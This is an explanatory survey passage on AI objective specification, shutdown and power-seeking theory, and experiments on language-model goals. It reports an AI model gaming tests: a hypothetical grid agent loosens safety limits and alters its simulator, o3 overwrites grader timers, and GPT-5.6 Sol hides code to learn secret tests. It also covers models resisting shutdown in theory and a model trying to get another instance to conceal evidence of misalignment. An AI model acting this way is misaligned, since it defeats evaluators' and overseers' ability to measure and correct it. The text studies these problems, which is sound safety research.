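Designers could try to avoid the problem by writing down everything that matters. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study how much information this would take for objectives that score outcomes and ignore how the agent produced them. They compare a robot with an untrained neural network, which falls over and achieves nothing, good or bad, with a superintelligent robot that maximises a random function of its camera images and might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. They call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a chosen threshold between the values of these two outcomes. Under their conditions, the danger comes from the agent's competence, and a clumsy agent with the same objective would be harmless.

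If the objective is to keep a very capable agent above the threshold, it must contain at least

bits ≥ (1/p) × D

of information about what the designer wants. Here p is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D measures how far the threshold lies above the value that comes from maximising a random objective. If the threshold is 0.5, the value from a random objective is 0.01 and p is one in a million, D is about 2.3 bits and the objective needs at least 2.3 million bits. That is about 0.3 megabytes, less than a typical phone photograph.

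Marklund and colleagues arrive at impossibly large amounts of information because they suppose that specifying one safe outcome might take terabytes and that the objective would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. The basic theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Human values are more regular. For example, someone who dislikes a power cut on Monday will dislike one on Tuesday. An extension of the theorem lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but still treats the groups as unrelated. The bound is therefore a good reason to doubt that a short list of rules would be safe, but a much weaker reason to doubt that a system trained on a large share of human writing could know enough about what people want.

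They also describe a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its objective rewards few outages and good results in simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. An engineer who noticed either trick could add a rule against it, but it is hard to anticipate every such trick before the agent finds it.

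### The paperclip maximiser

Bostrom's best-known example of instrumental convergence is a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The goal does not involve people, but almost everything people control, including metal, energy, factories and computers, would help the system achieve it. Switching the system off, or changing its goal to making staples, would lead to fewer paperclips, so the system has a reason to prevent both. It also has a reason to take control away from people, who might interfere and who use resources that could become paperclips.

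A purely intellectual goal could have the same effect. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) cites the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's example of a machine that is told to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and turns the planet into computers.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the usual argument conflates claims of very different strength. It is fairly clear that power would help an agent achieve many goals, but it does not follow that the agent will pursue power, let alone to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help most people achieve their goals, yet few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law.

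Bostrom's example stipulates that the paperclip maximiser values nothing but paperclips. A maximiser whose objective leaves something out is similar, because it gives no weight to whatever is missing. However, for a system that gives even moderate weight to human welfare, the losses from taking over the world might outweigh the gains.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner and colleagues tried to formalise instrumental convergence mathematically. They study an agent in a Markov decision process, a model in which the agent moves between a finite number of states and gets a reward that depends on the state. They define the power of a state as roughly how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state can expect a reward of 1/2, one that can choose between two states can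 expect 2/3, and one that can choose among nine can expect 9/10.

A small case shows how the theorems work. An agent that maximises its long-run average reward can stay for ever in any one of three rooms or be off for ever. There are 24 ways to distribute four different rewards over these four states. Being off has the highest reward in 6 of them, and the agent avoids shutdown in the other 18. With 999 rooms it would avoid shutdown in 99.9 per cent of cases.

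The general theorems start from any reward function and consider every way of reshuffling its rewards among the states. Suppose the options that one action leads to include a relabelled copy of the options that another leads to. Then, under certain conditions on how the states connect, the action with more options is optimal for at least as many of the reshuffled reward functions as the other. When the agent maximises its long-run average reward, the same reasoning covers many environments in which shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave. In Pac-Man, for example, staying alive is optimal for most reward functions, including many unrelated to the game's score.

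The theorems do not prove that a trained system will seek power. They concern optimal behaviour in finite environments, but real systems rarely learn optimal behaviour. They also give equal weight to every reshuffled version of a reward function, although developers try to choose good ones. Turner and colleagues acknowledge these limits, and they only conjecture that agents will accumulate resources at others' expense. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), addresses the problem of extending the theory to learned behaviour.

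Thorstad uses an example called Dreamland to show how much the argument depends on how states are counted. The example replaces the single off state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland has 1,000 states and three rooms remain outside it, about 99.7 per cent of the ways to distribute the rewards make Dreamland the best choice. By the same reasoning that predicts resistance to shutdown, most agents would enter Dreamland and stay there. If one replies that an intelligent agent would see these states as much the same, then the number of states no longer indicates what agents want, which undermines the original argument too.

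Thorstad adds that learning does not pick values at random. A person who would rather help an old woman across the road than rob her did not get those values by luck, even though many worse ones are conceivable. In support, he reports that he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, and it refused. This is good evidence that the model can predict what people would object to, but weaker evidence about how a system would behave after long training on a measurable target, because a system can predict its designers' objections and pursue the target anyway.

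The theorems are most useful as a warning about what happens if nobody designs for shutdown. Accepting shutdown is a special feature of an agent's goals that developers have to build in. They could do so directly, or build systems that optimise less hard.

### Choosing at random from the top

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a design called a quantiliser. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system whose only goal is to make money on the stock market, even if it causes a crash. A maximiser would search every strategy for the most profitable one. A quantiliser starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the trades that human brokers make, ranks the actions by expected profit, and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

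To see why this limits the danger, let γ(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution. The quantiliser discards all but the top fraction q and scales up the probabilities of the remaining actions so that they add up to 1. Each of these actions then has a probability of γ(a)/q, and every other action has a probability of 0. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. If H(a) is the harm that action a causes, and harm is never negative, then

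expected harm ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a) × H(a)

The sum is the expected harm under the trusted distribution. If the sum is 0.001 and q is 0.01, the quantiliser's expected harm is at most 0.001/0.01 = 0.1. This limit does not depend on how capable the system is or on what its objective leaves out.

The worst case can occur if the dangerous actions are also very profitable. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 trades by human brokers would cause a crash, and all 100 are among the 1,000 most profitable. A quantiliser that picks at random from those 1,000, the top 1 per cent, has a 10 per cent chance of causing a crash. A larger q would be safer but less profitable. With q at 0.5, the chance of a crash would be at most 0.2 per cent, but the system would do little better than an average broker.

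The usefulness of the bound depends on the trusted distribution. Human brokers rarely crash the market partly because each of them trades small sums, and the same strategies could be dangerous for a system that manages a thousand times as much money. There may be no trusted distribution for tasks that nobody has ever done, such as designing a new kind of factory. The bound is also useless if the possible harm is so great that even the trusted distribution has a high expected harm.

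Repeated choices weaken the guarantee much faster. If a quantiliser makes ten choices, each with an expected harm of up to 0.1, the total can reach 1. The problem is worse when the harm comes from a combination of steps. Suppose a disaster requires three unusual actions in a row, and a human broker has a one-in-a-thousand chance of taking each, so a one-in-a-billion chance of taking all three. A quantiliser that chooses each step separately could raise the chance of each to one in ten, and the chance of all three to one in a thousand, which is a million times higher. Choosing a whole plan at once would restore the original limit, but the developer would then need a trusted distribution over whole plans, and the plan could not respond to surprises unless it included instructions for them.

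### Staying close to trusted behaviour

Developers of language models already use a related method. When they train a model to score highly on a reward model, they subtract a penalty from its score for moving away from the original model's behaviour. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

Marklund and colleagues prove a result they call Goldilocks' law about penalties of this kind. However little information designers can give about what they want, there is some objective and some level of optimisation pressure at which the system does better than the best policy that uses no information. The result requires only that the best no-information policies sometimes differ in how well they turn out. It doesn't show how to find the right level of pressure, and a designer who raised the pressure step by step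 might recognise the limit only after crossing it.

A KL penalty also has a loophole that a quantiliser lacks. Suppose the original model produces a bizarre answer once in a billion times, and the reward model mistakenly gives it a score of a million. A new model that produces this answer once in a thousand times, and otherwise behaves as before, gains about 1,000 in average score. Its KL divergence from the original is less than 0.02 bits, so the penalty barely increases. A quantiliser with q at 0.01 could produce the answer at most once in ten million times. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the original model's scores have a heavy tail, some models have both an arbitrarily high average score and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. The extreme scores they found in an actual reward model were too small and too improbable to exploit this way.

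### Settling for good enough

A satisficer accepts any option that reaches a set standard, such as making at least 100 paperclips. It has no reason to turn the planet into paperclips, but no reason to avoid it either, since a million paperclips meets the standard as well as 100 does. If its goal is to maximise the probability of having 100 paperclips, it may keep working after it has made them. It could be 99.9 per cent sure that it has counted correctly and still build more sensors, or guards, to reach 99.99 per cent.

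A satisficer that picks at random among acceptable options is safer, and Kwa and colleagues note that their results on score thresholds could describe it. In the heavy-tailed example, a satisficer that accepts any plan scoring above 10 gets a true value of about 0.2, and raising the threshold to 40 reduces this to about 0.05. If the satisficer draws its options from a trusted distribution, it is a quantiliser whose q is the share of options that meet the standard. The risk therefore depends on how rarely options meet the standard. If only one trusted action in a million does, harm can rise by a factor of up to a million, and the designer may not know that the standard is so demanding.

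### Penalising side effects

An impact penalty lowers a system's score whenever the system changes the world in ways its task does not require. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that in the ideal case, where the system keeps every attribute outside its objective constant, every gain on a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain.

In their recommendation example, however, this ideal robot would achieve nothing at first. Diversity and well-being start at 7 and take up 98 of the 100 units available, so revenue and engagement cannot rise above 1 while the other two stay at 7. The most useful change would be to reduce the plentiful attributes, which the penalty prevents. The designer could avoid this problem by putting revenue and diversity in the objective and holding the other two constant. The robot would then raise revenue from 1 to 5 and lower diversity from 7 to 5, after which the designer could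 do the same with engagement and well-being. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that alternating in this way leads to the best possible state, which here has a utility of 20.

The main objection is that nobody can list all the attributes the robot should leave alone, which is why the objective was incomplete. Some researchers have instead proposed penalising any difference from how the world would have been without the AI system. A system with this penalty might try to hide its success. For example, if it cured a patient who would otherwise have died, the patient's survival would count as an impact.

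### Keeping the system unsure of its goal

A system that knows it may have misunderstood its goal has a reason to let people correct it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell modelled this in 2017 as the off-switch game. Suppose a system wants to do what its user wants, and thinks its plan has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to the user and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting without asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the system lets the user decide, and the user knows whether the plan is good, the user will stop a bad plan and the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The system therefore prefers to leave the off switch working.

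This incentive depends on how often the user is wrong. If the user makes the wrong decision with probability e, letting the user decide is worth 6 − 10e, so the system prefers to act alone when e is above 40 per cent. As the system learns, it becomes more confident, and once it is 95 per cent sure that the plan is good, it prefers to act alone if the user is wrong more than 5 per cent of the time. This would be harmless if the system's confidence were always justified, but a system whose training ruled out the truth from the start could become very confident of something false and stop deferring to the user when correction matters most.

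Marklund and colleagues suggest that continued learning about human preferences might reduce the danger without limiting what a system can do. The system could ask people about particular situations as it meets them, so it would not need a complete objective in advance. This addresses their information bound fairly well for slow decisions, but it helps less with decisions that a system must make in milliseconds, or with outcomes that people cannot judge until it is too late to reverse them.

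### Preferences that permit shutdown

Designers could also try to make a system neutral about shutdown. A system that prefers to keep running will resist shutdown, and one that prefers to be off may misbehave so that people switch it off. Exact indifference avoids both problems but is fragile, because even the smallest additional benefit from running longer would make the system prefer to keep running.

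Thornley, who used preferential gaps to show that an agent can avoid exploitation without maximising utility, has proposed using them to solve this problem too. If the system would run for the same length of time either way, it would prefer more paperclips to fewer. But it would have no preference between running for a short time and a long time, even if the number of paperclips in either case changed slightly. It would therefore have no reason to give up even one paperclip to make shutdown more or less likely.

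Such a system would still need a separate reason to maintain its off switch and to build successors that also permitted shutdown. Its designers would have to train the gap into it and check that it survived further training. Turner and colleagues' counting argument might suggest that training is unlikely to find such unusual preferences. Thorstad gives a reason to be less pessimistic, which is that the number of conceivable goals that favour staying on is little evidence of which goals a well-chosen training process will produce. Neither argument settles how reliably developers could train for the gap, and finding out would take experiments.

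### Whether a limited design can survive competition

Each of these designs gives up some performance, which competitors may not do. If errors are normally distributed, a quantiliser that picks from the top 1 per cent of plans gets an average true value of about 1.9, compared with 2.3 for a maximiser that takes the best of 1,000 plans. Customers who could measure true value would pay more for the maximiser's plans, unless they valued the quantiliser's lower risk enough to make up the difference.

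With the heavy-tailed error, the quantiliser's plan is worth about 0.2 and the maximiser's 0.08, so the limited design is better. It may still lose if customers can see only the proxy, because the maximiser's plan typically scores around 40 on the proxy, while the quantiliser's averages about 20. Similarly, a company that stopped optimising its recommendation system halfway would have a better product than a rival that continued, but it would earn less of the advertising revenue that pays for the next round of expansion.

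Competition can still favour limits when harm comes quickly and falls on the buyer. Few companies would keep a trading system that had a 10 per cent chance of bankrupting them each day, however much it earned.

Finnveden and colleagues argue that a system with good values can compete as hard as a ruthless one and help people later. This does not show that a system with limited optimisation can compete as hard, because the limit has to apply during the competition. A quantiliser that dropped its limit until it had won would expose everyone to the danger the limit was meant to prevent.

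A limited system might also undo its own limits by building a successor without them. The easiest way for a satisficer to reach its standard could be to build a maximiser. A quantiliser's bound would limit how often it did this, but that could still be too often if human programmers regularly build maximisers.

Limited designs have the best prospects where their developer has a large lead, or where rivals accept the same limits and can check that others keep to them. A developer two years ahead could lose a fifth of its system's performance and still be ahead, while one two weeks ahead probably could not. Having one dominant developer could therefore be safer in this respect than a close race, but only if that developer chose to limit its system.

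## Experiments on the goals of single models

Experiments show that language models trained on a slightly wrong objective often depart from their developers' intentions, which makes limits on optimisation more important. It is harder to measure whether these models also have stable goals of their own that one utility function could describe, and the best-known results seem to conflict.

### When a proxy stops helping

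Researchers had often seen Goodhart's law at work in language models, but measuring it carefully would have taken a very large number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a reference reward model of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). They used it to choose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those choices. They then optimised a language model's answers for a proxy's score and tracked the reference model's score, which they treated as the true reward.

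The team tried two methods. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training repeatedly adjusts the language model towards answers with high proxy scores. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, so that d measures how far behaviour has moved. These curves fitted the true reward R:

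best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

A larger α means optimisation helps more at first, and a larger β means over-optimisation sets in sooner. For best-of-n sampling, d depends only on n, because d² = log n − (n − 1)/n. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the true reward changes as follows.

| Answers to choose from | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
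| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 150 | 2 | 1 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0 |

In this example, the answer with the highest proxy score out of 24 million is no better than a single answer. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 answers, then tested it successfully on up to 60,000. Under the reinforcement learning formula, the true reward returns to its starting level when d is about 2.7 times the value at which it peaks.

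Independent, normally distributed errors in the proxy would not have made the true reward fall. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mostly from answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy trained on answers where longer was better may keep rewarding length when it no longer helps. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so more optimisation was possible before the true reward fell. A language model with 6 billion parameters began with better answers than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but the true reward peaked at almost the same distance for both, and the gap between proxy score and true reward was nearly the same. The more capable model therefore did not exploit the proxy more, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

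The reference model stands in for human judgement, and it may share errors with proxies of the same design. However, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites later work that found the same rise and fall in methods that train on preferences directly, without a reward model. Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might not hold for language models that could actively manipulate the proxy, which theirs were too weak to do.

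### Reward hacking in recent models

Reward hacking means raising a score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the intended task. METR, a research organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, describes in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) how OpenAI's model o3 did this on programming and research tasks. In 6 of 24 attempts to speed up a piece of code, the model used tricks such as overwriting the grader's timer or copying the grader's answer. On one other task, it reward hacked in every attempt.

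Reward hacking was more than 43 times as common on METR's RE-Bench tasks as on its HCAST tasks. METR suggests this may be because the model could read the entire scoring function on RE-Bench, which made the function easier to bypass and may have prompted the model to consider doing so. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder.

A single model's hacking rate can vary just as widely between benchmarks. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 exploited no tasks. In *SpecBench* (2026), the same model had a hacking rate of 84 per cent on tasks to speed up low-level code. A low rate on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model will not cheat elsewhere. *SpecBench* also found that the gap between the proxy score and the real one widened when models could take more steps, much as it did with more optimisation in the 2022 experiment. Making the models criticise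 their own work reduced hacking from 78.5 to about 60 per cent under some settings and did not help under others.

Reinforcement learning may affect reward hacking more than model size does. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* measured an exploit rate of 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the highest among the models it compared. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) compares this with a rate of 0.6 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, a sibling model without the same reinforcement learning. The survey calls the comparison suggestive because it covers only one family of models, and does not infer a general effect of scale.

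*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) found that, on five suites of tasks for AI agents, reward hacking generally became more common with successive model releases before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, though not with every release. The study counted a task as a violation if any attempt at it was one, and according to the paper, the rates also depend on how many loopholes each task leaves open. A newer model might hack more because it is more inclined to, or because it can find loopholes that older models missed.

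### The case of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, reward hacking made METR's time horizon, one of the best-known measures of AI capability, almost unusable for a leading model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is an estimate of how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR (2026) detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

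METR's definition of cheating includes exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies the task forbids. In its intermediate submissions for one task, the model hid code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

Suppose a model attempts a task ten times, solving it honestly four times, cheating three times and failing three times. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 57 per cent if testers discard the three cheating attempts, and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. The task is beyond the model's 50 per cent mark by the first method and within it by the other two. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differed far more across these methods.

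| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating attempts left it with no data on several long tasks that would have been especially informative, and 270 hours is far beyond the range the tasks can measure. The standard method also has a drawback, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. METR instead used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. The distance between developers matters a great deal in models of a decisive lead, but an outsider's estimate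 of it could vary widely depending on how testers treated cheating.

The result is weaker evidence about GPT-5.6 Sol's goals. Perhaps training gave it a general tendency to get high scores by any available method. But METR notes that prompts and the wording of instructions can also affect how often a model cheats, and the test doesn't show that high scores were a goal for the model after a task ended.

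METR finds it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was overt, because OpenAI's monitoring would probably also catch worse tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since those models could have learned to evade detection. OpenAI had already reported incidents in which the model tried to get another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment. Checking whether a model has better goals or is just better at hiding misbehaviour would require deep access to a developer's internal systems, which METR did not have. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the arrangement as formal oversight.

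### Preferences that fit a utility function

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for models' own goals, whereas reward hacking shows what models do to a target that someone else has set. They wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property, and asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes by answering only "A" or "B".

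A model does not always give the same answer, so the team asked repeatedly, swapped the order of the options and combined the results. It then fitted a statistical model in which each outcome has an average utility μ and some random variation σ²:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If the average utilities of two outcomes differ by 1 and their variances add up to 1, the language model should choose the outcome with the higher average utility about 84 per cent of the time. The more closely these predictions match choices that the team left out of the fit, the more coherent the preferences are.

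Larger models had more coherent preferences. The chance that a model's preferences among three outcomes were circular fell below 1 per cent for the largest models, compared with the 25 per cent expected if a model chose at random between each pair. Larger models also came closer to valuing gambles as an expected-utility maximiser would, even when they had to work out the probabilities themselves, as in questions about an election.

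The team also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire at a certain museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. This is well above chance when there are many options, but a strict maximiser would have named that option every time.

Some results resemble what early writers on AI predicted. Larger models gave lower ratings to futures in which their preferences, especially strong ones, would be reversed, as one would expect of a system that protects its utility function. However, Mazeika and colleagues do not claim that current models actively resist changes to their values, and they found that larger models disliked gaining power by coercion more strongly than smaller ones did.

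Another of their findings fits poorly with a single fixed utility function. GPT-4o valued delayed money according to a hyperbolic curve, and such curves fitted larger models better. Suppose an agent divides the value of a payment by one plus the number of months until it arrives. It prefers $100 now to $150 in a month, which is worth only $75 to it. A year earlier it would have preferred the $150, because the two payments would have been worth about $7.70 and $10.70. An agent that followed this rule would keep abandoning its own plans. The researchers did not check whether GPT-4o did so as time passed.

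The preferences of different models also became more alike with scale, perhaps because developers train them on much the same text. If this continued, the goals of several leading systems might vary less than one would expect from the number of developers. Systems with similar goals could still conflict if each put itself first, and GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American.

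### Whether the preferences guide behaviour

Critics of *Utility Engineering* pointed out that the order of the options sometimes affected a model's answer more than their content did. Averaging over both orders removes this bias from the estimates, and a model that has to choose may always answer "A" because it is indifferent. The effect of framing is harder to dismiss. A commenter on *Frontier LLM race sex exchange rates*, a post that applied the method to newer models, thought the models' ethical preferences were probably reasonably consistent, but that rewording the question would change their size and likely their direction.

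*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) replicates the original measurements but casts doubt on their importance. Zhou and Ackerman fitted utilities for seven newer models in four areas, including countries and political policies, and correctly predicted an average of 94.4 per cent of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. They told each model that if its text won, the sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other language models judged the texts in pairs without knowing which outcome was attached to each.

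If the preferences acted as incentives, the models should have written better texts for the outcomes they preferred. Those texts won 51.2 per cent of decided comparisons (confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6), which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could write better when asked directly to make an effort, and the resulting texts won 76.8 per cent of the time. Texts written for a plainly harmful cause won only 40.5 per cent of the time against texts with no cause attached.

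The experiment tests only one way that preferences could affect a model's actions. A model might not treat an imaginary sponsor's promise as real, or might always write as well as it can unless the prompt asks for more. It could still act on its preferences when choosing what to do rather than how well to do it, as in the question about the museum fire. Still, Zhou and Ackerman show that a coherent ranking is not enough to establish that a model is working towards the outcomes it ranks highest.

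Coherence can also fail when the type of question changes. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) gave six models descriptions of what a person wanted from a flight, apartment or hotel and asked for numerical judgements. No single stable utility function, measured in dollars, could reproduce the answers, and the disagreement was greatest between different types of query. The models were judging on another person's behalf, so the results reveal little about any goals of their own, but they do show that the utility function a model seems to have can depend on the type of question.

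Such inconsistencies may not last. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reports that violations of rationality in language models can have real consequences, but that interventions can reduce them. It cites studies in which newer models made fewer such mistakes, and in which training greatly improved how models updated their probabilities on new evidence. Developers who want reliable assistants have a reason to provide this training.

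### Whether failures look like a wrong goal

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, approached coherence through mistakes. The "hot mess" hypothesis holds that more intelligent systems behave less as if they had one goal, so their failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong objective. To test it, the team gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split the error into two parts:

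error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Bias is how far the average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much the answers differ from each other. Suppose the correct answer is 10. A model that always answers 7 has an average squared error of 9, all of it from bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has the same error, but its average answer is correct, so all of the error comes from variance and its error-incoherence is 1.

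The experiments tested models including Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Because longer reasoning could reflect harder questions, the team also compared shorter and longer attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were more incoherent, although their average accuracy was similar.

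*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers an explanation based on the questions rather than the models. For some questions, a short argument may be able to support only one answer, while a long argument can support several. Longer attempts would then spread over more answers whoever was reasoning. The comparison within questions does not rule this out, so the correlation is better established than its cause.

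The results for model size were mixed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions. On the hardest questions, it stayed level or rose, though the results were noisy. Separately, the team trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that the networks learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

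*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a forum post, argues that coherence stayed the same or improved with size in most of the experiments, and that the measure is misleading because it is a ratio of variance to total error. If a larger model cut bias² from 60 to 10 and variance from 40 to 20, its total error would fall from 100 to 30 and it would be more consistent in absolute terms, but its error-incoherence would rise from 40 to 67 per cent. A very capable system that almost never failed could score close to 1 and still pursue its aims effectively.

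In the discussion of *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, members of the research team agreed that the word "coherence" had confused readers, and they revised their blog post about the work. They defended their main findings that greater intelligence did not consistently make errors less incoherent and that the link between incoherence and task length was very robust. They also argued that low bias is good news, because any unintended goal would then differ from one run to the next. This argument is reasonable for ordinary mistakes, but answers can vary while the goal stays the same. For example, a system that deliberately failed a four-option test by choosing at random among the three wrong answers would have an error-incoherence of one-third, measured by squared error.

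### What greater capability changes

*Utility Engineering* and *The Hot Mess of AI* can both be right because they measure different parts of behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues combined many one-letter answers into a ranking and treated most of the variation as noise around it. Hägele and colleagues measured that kind of variation in long tasks, and only as a share of the models' errors. A person can likewise have settled opinions about which countries are best to live in and still make erratic mistakes on a tax return. A larger model could have a more orderly ranking and make fewer mistakes overall, while the mistakes it still makes become less predictable.

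To support the claim that more capable systems become maximisers of one function, experiments would have to find the same orderly ranking of outcomes under different kinds of question. They would also have to show that the ranking guides what the system does and lasts through long tasks. Current evidence supports such a ranking within one kind of question, is mixed on whether it guides action, and suggests that failures become less consistent on long tasks. This counts against expecting a single fixed goal to appear through scale alone. It is much weaker evidence about systems that developers train to stay on task for weeks, which companies have strong commercial reasons to build.

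The hot mess results also do little to reduce concern about proxy objectives, because Hägele and colleagues chose tasks where the target was essentially what people wanted. They point out that where the training objective is wrong, a more capable model will follow it more closely and with less variance, so the objective itself could become the main source of error. Reward hacking is an early form of this problem, and a system could do serious damage through it one task at a time, without a goal connecting the tasks.

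To show evidence of a lasting goal, a model would have to give up reward on many unrelated tasks to bring about the same outcome each time, ideally one it also ranked highly when asked. The competition experiment tested for a much milder effect, a slightly better essay for a preferred cause, and did not find it.

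## Experiments on AI systems interacting with one another

A model's behaviour on its own is a poor guide to how a group of models will behave, because each model's output becomes another's input. Researchers have therefore let models talk, play games and trade with one another to see what state they end up in. The term "attractor" is more literal here than in world politics, because researchers can restart the same group many times from different starting points and check whether it ends up in the same state.

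### Where debates between models end up

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) describes debates between pairs of language models on 20 controversial topics, from zoos to the corporate tax rate. One model supported a proposal and the other opposed it. Some debates were between copies of the same model, and others were between different models. Seven models took part in the main experiments, where each debate lasted 20 turns. An eighth, Claude Opus 4.5, debated only itself, for 10 turns.

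A separate program turned each reply into a list of 384 numbers, so that similar replies lay close together. The researchers then subtracted each topic's average to remove differences between topics. When a model debated itself, its replies started in a region that all the models shared and moved towards a region of its own. This also happened when neither copy had a side to defend. When the researchers ran a debate three times, the runs ended in comparable places.

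Ko and Geiping measured how distinct these regions were with a basin separation score:

score = average squared distance between the model's endings and those of the nearest other model ÷ average squared distance of the model's endings from their own centre

The scores ran from 1.50 for Nvidia's Nemotron to 4.08 for Google's Gemini Flash. Ko and Geiping treat any score above 1 as evidence of separation, but the formula cannot give less than 1. It is equivalent to

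score = 1 + (spread of the other model's endings + squared distance between the two centres) ÷ spread of the model's own endings

Two models whose endings were scattered equally widely around the same point would score 2, and four of the eight models score less than that. Even in Gemini Flash's score of 4.08, the wide scatter of its nearest neighbour, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, contributes more (about 2) than the distance between the two models' centres (about 1.1).

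A silhouette score is better evidence. It runs from −1 to 1 and is high when the members of each group lie close together and far from other groups. Grouping the endings by model gave 0.066, and grouping them by topic gave −0.032. The effect of the model is weak but very unlikely to be due to chance. The endings also remained varied. Between the first turn and the last, the spread across topics shrank for three models and grew for five, so most models settled into a broad manner of talking rather than one fixed end point.

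### How far one model pulls another

Ko and Geiping measured influence in debates between different models by comparing where each model ended up with where it ended up when debating itself. Suppose model A ends at 0 on a line when it debates itself, and model B ends at 10. When they debate each other, A ends at 4 and B at 9. A has moved 0.4 of the way towards B, and B has moved 0.1 of the way towards A, so B's dominance is the difference, 0.3. The gap between them has shrunk from 10 to 5, a contraction of 50 per cent.

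The distance between models shrank by an average of 23.6 per cent over 17 pairs, so models usually moved closer together but kept most of their differences. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 moved only 0.27 of the way towards its partners on average, and all five of them moved further towards it than it moved towards them. Its dominance ranged from 0.54 over Nemotron to 0.04 over Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, which is too small to distinguish from zero. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano moved the furthest, 0.67 of the way, but it had only one partner.

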